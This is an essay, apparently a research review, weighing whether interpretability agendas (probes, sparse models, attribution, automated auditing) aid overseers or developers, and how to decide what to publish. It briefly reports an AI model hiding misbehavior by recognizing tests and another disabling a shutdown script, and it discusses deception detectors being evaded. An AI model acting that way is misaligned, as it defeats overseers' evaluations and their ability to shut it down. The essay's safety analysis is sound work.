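Interpretability researchers disagree about what their field is for, and their aims affect whether their work is likely to help overseers or developers more. Barez and colleagues sort the field into six orientations. Pragmatic researchers work on current safety problems with whatever method succeeds, while ambitious ones want a complete account of how a model computes its answers. Developmental interpretability studies how abilities form during training, and interpretability across time uses that knowledge to predict and prevent bad behavior. Introspective interpretability trains models to explain themselves. Automated interpretability uses AI systems to do the analysis.

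| Orientation | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Ambitious interpretability is the only orientation that Barez and colleagues rate as highly robust to a deceptive model, but they also expect it to take a long time and scale poorly. They don't rate how much each orientation might advance capabilities. Judging that requires looking at what researchers have achieved so far and who has used their results.

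Some agendas don't fit neatly into any of the six. Barez and colleagues suggest that building models to be interpretable may belong to a separate "engineering" orientation. Attempts to learn from superhuman models or to develop a general theory of deep learning don't clearly fit any of them either.

### Monitoring, auditing and the pragmatic agenda

Monitoring probes have the strongest case as oversight research, because they catch misuse with little compute and don't change the model. The capability gains come from other uses of the same probes, such as choosing among a model's answers or rewarding it in training. Auditing tools have even less effect on capabilities, but their benefit to overseers is less certain, because black-box tools did better in the largest set of auditing games.

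In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had told the podcast host Robert Wiblin earlier that year that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new approach. Researchers start from a long-term safety goal, then pick a proxy task, a problem in today's models that lets them measure progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new tools only when those fail.

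The team learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but that measure showed little about their usefulness. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers steered the model away from this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the steering direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% is hard to interpret because steering may have changed the model's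 behavior in other ways, but without steering the tests would have been badly misleading.

The simplest method can be to read a model's reasoning and change the prompt, without examining its internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified the priority in the prompt, it always complied.

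The agenda has also produced at least one finding of interest to developers. Two researchers supervised by the team compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only decides when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The hybrid doesn't cut costs by itself, because it still needs the reasoning model, but it suggests that developers might be able to teach the same skill at lower cost.

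Pragmatic interpretability probably favors oversight, because researchers choose their problems for safety reasons and compare their methods with simple alternatives. But a proxy task measures only progress towards the safety goal, so researchers have to test for capability gains separately. A proxy can also be misleading. For example, a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

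### Reverse engineering whole models

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal that Google DeepMind's team gave up. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a rough and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects deep understanding to carry over better to future models, because people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working.

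Gao points to how much simpler circuits have become. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behavior. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is a small part of a head). However, the newer circuits come from models his team trained to be easy to understand. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker ones. His medium-term target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

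One commenter doubted that anyone could ever fully understand a large model. AI models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, an investigator would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. Models also exhibit self-repair, meaning that when researchers switch off one component, others may take over its function.

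So far, this agenda has given overseers mostly demonstrations, such as the experiment that replaced Texas with California inside Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers have arguably gained more, since the discovery of induction heads influenced H3 and Mamba. One participant in the 2023 debate expected that solving superposition (the way models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons) would do more harm than good if powerful AI was far off, and more good the closer powerful AI was. Full understanding would be extremely valuable to overseers and possibly to developers, but nobody is close enough to it to say who would gain more.

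### Models built to be interpretable

Researchers can train a model to be easier to understand instead of trying to understand an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is not zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

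Researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can also explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in dense models.

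Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over everything it has read. In a very long list, the average should become too weak to detect, and when the researchers tested this, the model did leave out a bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so the researchers could use an explanation of an artificial model to predict a fault in ordinary ones. This is a good result for oversight, although a developer could use the same explanation to fix the fault.

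Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible.

They propose to study smaller sparse models, up to about the level of GPT-3, and look for the same patterns in larger dense models. They also want to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test on a different task worked less well. A sparse model that covered only one important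 subject, such as deception, might be affordable to train.

Restricting activations instead of weights may involve a smaller tradeoff. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only a few neurons in each layer activate for each token. To measure how understandable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron based on texts that strongly activate it, then use only that description to guess which of 20 other texts activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

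| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons per token | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text as well as a dense one. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss *L*, which measures prediction error, roughly follows

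*L* = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *K* is the number of active neurons and *M* is the total number per layer divided by 256. Reducing *K* makes predictions worse, but increasing *M* can compensate. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

Korznikov and colleagues find this encouraging because mixture-of-experts models, a common design, already make the same part of the network 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a mixture-of-experts model selects which blocks of neurons to run before running them, whereas the sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can keep the largest eight. A five-layer model trained on children's stories is also a very easy case.

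For now, such models may be most useful for testing other interpretability tools, because researchers know which units they contain. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with the right number of features on one layer. On average, its closest match to each true neuron had a similarity of only 0.465 (1 would be perfect), which matters for overseers who rely on sparse autoencoders. A transcoder, a similar tool that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

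The dispute about this agenda is over what would happen if sparse models became more efficient. Developers currently have no reason to use them in products, so the side effects on capabilities are close to zero. More efficient sparse models could help overseers a great deal, but the same advances might make all AI more efficient. Gao and colleagues hope for better software that skips the zeros, and for sparse mixture-of-experts models, both of which would interest any developer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports no sign that these techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models, so the present balance, which slightly favors oversight, may last for some time.

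### How abilities form during training

Developmental interpretability looks for stages in a model's training. One of its tools, the local learning coefficient, estimates a model's effective complexity. It can distinguish between two models with the same training loss and show when a model's internal organization changes.

Developmental interpretability is meant to explain, while interpretability across time is meant to put what researchers learn to use. Barez and colleagues describe two promising results. In one study, a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned it would be afterwards. In another, internal features linked to emergent misalignment sometimes revealed the problem before behavioral tests did. A developer with such warnings could stop a bad training run early.

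The most impressive preventive result came from filtering training data, which required no interpretability. Researchers removed information about biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning this information after 10,000 steps of malicious training on 300 million tokens. Barez and colleagues classify data filtering as a black-box method, so it belongs in the baseline that interpretability has to beat.

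Developers could also use forecasts of a model's abilities to abandon weak training runs or decide when to introduce new data. In 2023, someone worried that Nanda's study of grokking, in which a small model suddenly goes from memorizing examples to learning the general rule, might eventually improve capabilities. Another researcher replied that work on toy models was among the least worrying kinds. Neither side has much evidence. Developers have a practical advantage in this research because it requires versions of a model saved during training, which outsiders can rarely get.

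### Tracing behavior to training data

Training-data attribution asks which examples taught a model to do something. The simplest version follows from how training works. If a model takes one training step on an example, its loss on some test case changes by about

−*η* (∇*L*(test) · ∇*L*(train))

where *η* is the size of the step and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. If the two gradients point the same way, the training step reduces the loss on the test case, so the example helped. A method called TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model.

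Attribution can find influences that a text search would miss. When researchers used a related method on a Chinese translation of a passage about playing frisbee with a dog, the influential examples included translated sentences about a pop star's career.

Whether training-data attribution serves oversight or capabilities depends almost entirely on the test case, because the calculation is the same for both. An auditor chooses a case in which the model does something harmful and treats the training examples with the highest scores as possible causes, while a developer chooses one in which the model does something well and looks for more data like the highest-scoring examples.

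Attribution methods have produced results for both oversight and capabilities. Goodfire traced a problem in Olmo 3 to particular training pairs. In robotics, Orgad and colleagues report that researchers used influence functions, another attribution method, to remove harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. This is a larger capability gain than most from studying circuits, although it may not carry over to language models. The methods are still approximate, take a lot of compute to run on frontier models, and give results that vary between training runs. Better methods would probably help oversight and capabilities about equally.

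### Models trained to report on themselves

The easiest way to find out why a model did something would be to ask it. Introspective interpretability tries to make the answers trustworthy by training models to describe their own goals, tendencies and reasoning. Anyone could then question a model in an ordinary chat, without access to its activations. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy.

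Barez and colleagues also describe several ways self-reports fail. A model may make up a plausible explanation, contradict itself when someone rephrases the question, or tell people what they want to hear. A misaligned model might lie. They therefore recommend testing each claim by intervention. If a model says a piece of information determined its answer, changing that information should change the answer. They also warn that self-reports can never establish that a model has no hidden objective.

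Karvonen and colleagues' results also leave it unclear whether models have any special knowledge of themselves to report. Training a model to describe its internal processing can also reduce its general capability, and this may be the most direct side effect. McKernon and Shovelain's worry about self-improving AI applies here too, but it is more remote. On balance, this agenda leans towards aiding oversight, but it is least reliable when a model has a reason to deceive its overseers.

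### Automated interpretability

A large model has too many features for people to study by hand. In the usual automated method, one AI system reads texts that activate a feature and describes what the feature responds to. A second system uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and if the predictions are poor, the first system writes a new description. Newer systems also investigate circuits and audit whole models. The agents that used natural language autoencoders to find a planted flaw are probably the best example of how automation can help oversight.

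The agenda becomes harder to classify when agents also repair what they find. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) proposes a system that would both find and repair errors. Suppose a doctor uses an AI model for diagnosis and doubts one of its answers. An agent examines the model and reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different. The agent then finds the components responsible for the mistaken assumption, compares several ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects.

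The doctor would have real oversight, because they could see why the model made a mistake and correct it. Each correction would also make the model more accurate, and so more capable. Barez presents both as benefits of the system, which is still a proposal.

Permanent editing also removes the held-out check, because the tools that guided an edit can't give independent evidence that it worked. Barez and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which developers use automated interpretability to improve models that then do the interpreting. Scores could keep rising even if understanding doesn't improve.

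Errors also spread more easily when one system explains everything. Barez and colleagues recommend that people review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, and that auditors plant misleading features to test whether the system detects them. If a system explained a million features, a 5% sample would require people to read 50,000 explanations. A single dangerous feature with a wrong explanation would still have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so other checks, such as the planted features, matter more.

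Automation multiplies whatever its users ask for. The public evidence so far comes mostly from audits, but companies may not publish other uses.

### Learning from models that know more than people

In the best-known attempt to extract knowledge from a superhuman model, Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They found directions in its activations that corresponded to strategic ideas new to human players, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters who studied these positions became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interpretability can transfer knowledge from machines to people.

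AlphaZero itself did not improve, so a before-and-after test would show no capability gain. Overseers could benefit, because people who understand a model's ideas can better judge its advice. Olah already hoped for something like this in 2019.

The balance depends on the subject of the knowledge. Chess ideas can't make AI more powerful, but the same method could extract better ways to train models from a model that had learned them. The AlphaZero study also had a weak black-box baseline because AlphaZero can't talk, whereas a language model can explain much of what it has learned. Interpretability adds something only when the model can't or won't put its knowledge into words, as with the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues found inside models that never produced them. Developers would also want those answers. There are too few studies to support a general conclusion.

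### A general theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that researchers are beginning to develop a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. The paper calls this theory learning mechanics and compares it to a physics of neural networks, with mechanistic interpretability as their biology.

Their practical aims include better performance from the same computing power and data, faster training, and less trial and error in choosing settings, all of which are capability gains by definition. They also have safety aims. Governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and a theory could give interpretability researchers firmer foundations.

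The results so far are mostly practical. Scaling laws help companies decide how to use their computing power, and developers can choose some settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little role in everyday work on AI, so neither effect should be exaggerated.

The kind of theory researchers in this agenda want also suits developers better than overseers, because it is meant to predict average behavior accurately rather than to prove limits on the worst case. Accurate predictions of the average are what a developer needs to lower average loss. An overseer usually worries about the rare occasions when a model deceives someone, which an accurate average could hide. The theory might still help oversight indirectly, for instance by improving training-data attribution, but this agenda favors capabilities most clearly of those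 compared here.

### Should interpretability have to be useful?

Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They give proposals more credit for being precise and for having been tested. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this theme, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

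They know that some safety researchers see performance gains as a dual-use problem. They reply that the field should serve its human users, who want both safety and performance. For example, they hope interpretability will speed up progress by narrowing the range of model designs worth trying.

This standard might draw researchers towards capability work even if nobody intended it to. A researcher can show in an afternoon that a method raises a benchmark score. Showing that a tool detects real deception is much harder, because nobody knows which models are deceptive. If reviewers reward tested improvements of either kind, ambitious researchers will tend to choose the kind that is easier to test. The large share of capability and efficiency work in Zhang and colleagues' survey is consistent with this, although it doesn't show what caused the pattern.

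A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* doubted that capability incentives explain much of interpretability's popularity. The commenter argued that people like the field because they can complete well-defined projects and get quick feedback, and that its uselessness for capabilities may even have made it less popular. This is a plausible account of the field's history, but a weaker guide to what would happen under new incentives, now that some findings do improve models.

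Dropping the demand for usefulness wouldn't solve the problem. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter feared that focusing on practical payoff within ten years would discourage important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the same open-ended curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and so had helped create the danger.

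Orgad and colleagues' other demands, such as simple baselines, realistic models and checks for damage to unrelated abilities, would help overseers whether or not this one is kept. A safety-minded reviewer could keep them, give credit only for improvements in oversight, and ask authors to report any capability gain as a side effect.

### Verdicts and what would change them

The confidence levels in the table are rough judgments about each agenda as researchers now pursue it.

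| Agenda | Best result for oversight | Best result for capability | Verdict and confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring probes | Cheap detection of misuse in deployed models | Probe scores as a training reward | Favors oversight (high) | Developers routinely train on the probes that overseers rely on |
| Auditing tools | Agents find a planted flaw without the training data | None clear | Favors oversight (medium) | Black-box tools keep winning, even with stronger auditors and more deceptive models |
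| Pragmatic interpretability | Steering reveals misbehavior that test awareness had hidden | A hybrid recovers much of a reasoning model's performance | Favors oversight (medium) | Proxy tasks stop predicting success on real safety problems, or the work leads to cheaper reasoning training |
| Reverse engineering whole models | Small circuits that people can check by intervention | Induction heads influence H3 and Mamba | Unclear (low) | Researchers fully explain a model the size of GPT-1, and others use the explanation |
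| Models built to be interpretable | A circuit predicts a failure in dense models | None, and a large loss of efficiency | Favors oversight slightly (medium) | Sparse models become cheap enough for products |
| How abilities form | Internal warnings of misalignment before behavioral tests | The timing of induction heads helps to explain in-context learning | Unclear (low) | Forecasts work on frontier models, for either dangerous behavior or performance |
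| Tracing behavior to training data | Harmful training pairs found in Olmo 3's data | Leading robotics results with a third of the data | About even (medium) | One use proves much more reliable than the other in large language models |
| Models that report on themselves | Models disclose hidden goals after training | None clear | Leans towards oversight (low) | Reports stay accurate in models with a reason to lie, or models use self-knowledge to improve themselves |
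| Automated interpretability | Agents carry out audits at scale | Only proposals in public | Unclear (low) | Companies reveal what they use such agents for |
| Learning from superhuman models | Grandmasters learn ideas from AlphaZero | Probes find correct answers that models fail to give | Depends on the subject (low) | Researchers extract knowledge about AI development itself, or overseers use extracted knowledge to catch errors |
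| General theory of deep learning | None direct | Scaling laws, and settings that transfer to larger models | Favors capability (medium) | The theory predicts rare, dangerous behavior as well as averages |

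## Deciding what to work on and what to publish

Judging a whole research agenda helps a researcher choose a field, but it helps less with a particular result. Someone who builds monitoring probes could still find a mechanism that makes models cheaper to run. They would then have to decide whom to tell, and they couldn't take back what they shared, because once a finding is online, people save copies, and anyone who remembers the method can rebuild it.

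### Differential publishing

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan favor publishing by default, except when a result might advance capabilities more than alignment. Making AI safe will probably take many people building on one another's work, and newcomers without connections rarely see documents that circulate privately. Researchers also check their work more carefully when they know strangers will read it.

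Their proposal, differential publishing, is to match the audience to the risk. Researchers first show a result with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organizations, and publish one with low potential widely. Hobbhahn and Chan describe four levels of release:

| Level of release | Likely readers | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A small circle trusted to keep it confidential, usually without newcomers | Reaches the people most likely to use the result well |
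| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Probably the public audience with the largest share of people who care about alignment | Opens the result to anyone in the field |
| Paper on a preprint server | Academics, who rarely count blog posts as research | Academic recognition |
| Conference paper | A larger and more varied academic audience | Reputation |

Results don't always stay at the level where they were first shared. Nanda's study of grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. The three public levels also probably differ less than they did in 2023, because a company's research agents can read forum posts as easily as conference papers.

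A researcher deciding how widely to share a result can ask who needs it and what kind of result it is. Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, so a limited release may keep much of that benefit. They consider foundational insights the riskiest kind of result, because these can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Detection methods such as probes seem less risky, and further evidence for an earlier finding, such as one more circuit, carries very little risk. A researcher who is unsure should ask someone more senior. Beginners without a mentor needn't worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

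By these rules, OpenAI's researchers could publish their circuit for closing quotation marks anywhere, but the discovery of attention sinks should have gone to a few trusted readers first, because it revealed something general about how Transformers use attention. However, differential publishing restrains only researchers who already worry about capabilities. The people who discovered attention sinks were trying to make chatbots handle long conversations, so they had no reason to hold the result back.

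Hobbhahn and Chan also give a reason to withhold some results that wouldn't make models more capable. If researchers publish a good deception detector along with its test cases, companies may train their models against it, and it will stop being an independent check. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the method but keeping some trained probes and test cases private.

### Sharing within a closed group

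Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects interpretability researchers will eventually have to stop publishing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he thought that if the field succeeded enough to make a real difference to safety, it would start finding serious capability improvements before it had solved the safety problem. Researchers would need to start keeping their work private before then.

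He would like a network across several organizations whose members share results freely with one another and commit not to use them to push the capabilities frontier. He concedes that sharing less widely slows research. He also accepts that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brings powerful AI sooner, though he suspects that it doesn't. He thinks keeping direct capability research private matters much more.

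Nobody has shown how such a network would work. Bushnaq, who also contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, wrote that organizations had little infrastructure for exchanging sensitive results. He suggested confidentiality agreements and vetting, or at least agreements based on honor, and wanted these set up early because time would be scarcer later. In a 2023 discussion, someone asked how sharing within a trusted circle would work beyond a single organization. A supporter of the idea replied that they mostly meant keeping results within one research group, and had no better answer for independent researchers or small organizations.

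The network would also need people with access to the strongest models, and most of those people work for companies that compete on capabilities. An interpretability researcher at one of these companies can promise not to use a result to build a stronger model, but can't make that promise for colleagues.

How much secrecy harms interpretability research depends on how the field advances. If progress comes mainly from a few big insights, a small closed group might lose little. But if interpretability tools improve mainly through wide use, as a commenter on Soares's post argued, secrecy does far more harm. The commenter imagined a standard interpretability package for everyone who uses PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. Keeping such a package secret would slow oversight as well as capabilities.

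The short history of natural language autoencoders supports this view. Within months of their introduction, researchers found weaknesses in them and proposed a better way to train them. Several of the people who tested the tool had helped develop it, so a closed group could have done some of this work, but probably not all of it. Overseers who relied on a secret version would have been slower to learn of its weaknesses.

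### Choosing different projects

Nanda thinks researchers should worry less about what to publish and more about what to study. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he argues that most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. He wants a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and accepts that "do no harm" is an unrealistic standard for such a field. He hopes instead to influence its culture, and would be sad if interpretability researchers gained status by making models better rather than by understanding them.

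Casper, writing in the same post, agrees that it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, because other people may misuse or copy it. If someone does take on risky work, he thinks it should be someone who doesn't stand to profit from the result. This would exclude many researchers at AI companies, because a capability gain could raise the value of their shares. Another contributor, who gave only the name Richard, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work and thinks people concerned about AI have much bigger problems.

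McKernon and Shovelain are more cautious. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, they suggest that researchers consider safety topics with no application to capabilities, or safer topics within interpretability. They advise even researchers who are confident that their work does more good than harm to be careful about whom they tell. They compare powerful insights to the samples of smallpox that a few highly secure laboratories keep in case scientists need them. They admit the analogy is imperfect. One difference is that other researchers can discover the same insight independently, so keeping it secret may only delay its use.

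Choosing projects carefully works when researchers can see the danger at the start. Someone who sets out to reduce the compute that attention needs knows that success will advance capabilities. But a researcher who studies how a model recognizes repeated text may learn only at the end, or years later, that the findings are useful to engineers. Researchers who follow Nanda's advice will still get surprising results and need a way to decide whether to publish them.

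### Whether to publish a finding like induction heads

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studying induction heads could see that they had unexpectedly found something general about Transformers. This is a foundational insight on Hobbhahn and Chan's scale, so the researchers should have shown it to a few trusted people before publishing it.

They also had good reasons to publish. They had done the work to make AI safer, and there was little precedent for harm. A year later, Hobbhahn and Chan could name only two papers in which research into the inner workings of particular networks had led to a capability gain. Both cited induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this.

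Trusted readers of a private draft might not have predicted that an explanation of induction heads would help improve state space models. The H3 team could see how to use it because they knew what those models lacked, which a safety researcher probably would not have known. The people best able to recognize that a finding could improve models are often the capability researchers its discoverers would want to keep it from.

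A partial release would also have been difficult. Olsson and colleagues' test with random tokens resembles the recall tasks that the H3 team later used, but without it, other researchers would have struggled to check whether their own models had induction heads.

Judging by public evidence, publication did little harm, since H3 didn't last and Mamba probably didn't depend on the finding. The benefit to oversight is also hard to measure. In 2023, one researcher admired Anthropic's work on circuits but thought publishing it had been quite harmful, because it inspired people to improve architectures as well as to study them. This researcher preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops. Nanda replied that the work could attract many researchers to interpretability, which would be a huge benefit if they did useful alignment research. Nobody has measured how many people it attracted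 or what they have contributed to oversight.

Publishing was reasonable given what the researchers knew in 2022. Circulating the work privately for a few months might have delayed H3 by about as long, but it would also have delayed everyone who wanted to study circuits. Still, the good outcome was partly luck, because the same decision would now look like a serious mistake if H3 had replaced attention in large models as successfully as it solved the small tasks.

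A comparable finding deserves more caution today, because research agents could apply it much faster than the H3 team did. A private review before publication would give the discoverers time to look for such uses themselves, perhaps with agents. That search would partly solve the problem of finding trusted readers who know enough about architectures.

### What companies and funders do

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023 and still on its website in 2026, says that the company generally does not publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic counts making language models more efficient as capabilities research. It classes mechanistic interpretability as "alignment science", research into whether models are really aligned and how well alignment methods work.

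These categories aren't enough to decide what to publish, because a finding from alignment science, such as induction heads, can suggest a more efficient model. When someone raised this problem in 2023, citing Hyena, an Anthropic researcher replied that the company does not regard any research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe. That may be true, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the procedure works or how often it has stopped an interpretability paper.

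Withholding information to avoid speeding up other developers can interfere with oversight. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence on research acceleration from METR's November 2026 assessment, though this case does not concern interpretability specifically. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

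A similar arrangement might let independent evaluators examine a dangerous interpretability finding in full while the public learned only what it implied for safety. However, the public would have to trust the evaluators, and other researchers couldn't test the method. It would also be hard to tell whether a company had withheld a finding for safety or for commercial advantage, because a finding that could speed up other developers' work would also be valuable to competitors.

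Interpretability companies have commercial reasons both to publish and to keep secrets. Goodfire describes its mission as building "safe and powerful AI", and customers may pay for either quality. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire says it expects to release substantial amounts of its interpretability work, partly because developers need a variety of tools to train with some and test with others. It also says it isn't trying to create superintelligence through self-improving AI. The essay gives no rule for deciding which results would be too dangerous to release.

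Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in business, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He said competitors who didn't want this should invest more in interpretability too. Such competition could fund a lot of oversight research, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their best methods secret. Amodei supports laws that would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure would help companies learn from one another, and a company could describe its tests without publishing every finding behind them.

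Soares's network would keep a dangerous finding from everyone who might use it to build stronger models, including its members' own employers. Commercial secrecy is different, because a company that withholds a finding from competitors can still use it in its next model. In the 2023 discussion, one participant suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce insights that would help with capabilities, if only because its colleagues would find them exciting. Another thought the team probably chose its research directions almost independently. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

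To meet Soares's standard, a company would need a barrier between its teams as well as a rule about publication. Its interpretability researchers could report a dangerous finding to a review group that had no role in building models, and the group would decide whether anyone else should see it. By withholding the finding, the company would give up an improvement that a competitor might discover later.

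Funders can influence these decisions before the work begins, but they can also discourage caution. Hobbhahn and Chan note that publishing gives organizations legitimacy with grantmakers, among other audiences. If funders judge applicants mainly by their published papers, withholding a dangerous result will hurt a researcher's next application. A funder could avoid this by accepting confidential reports as evidence of good work. It could also ask applicants to answer the X-Risk Sheet's questions about side effects on capabilities, and to name the people they would consult if a result proved more useful to developers than expected.
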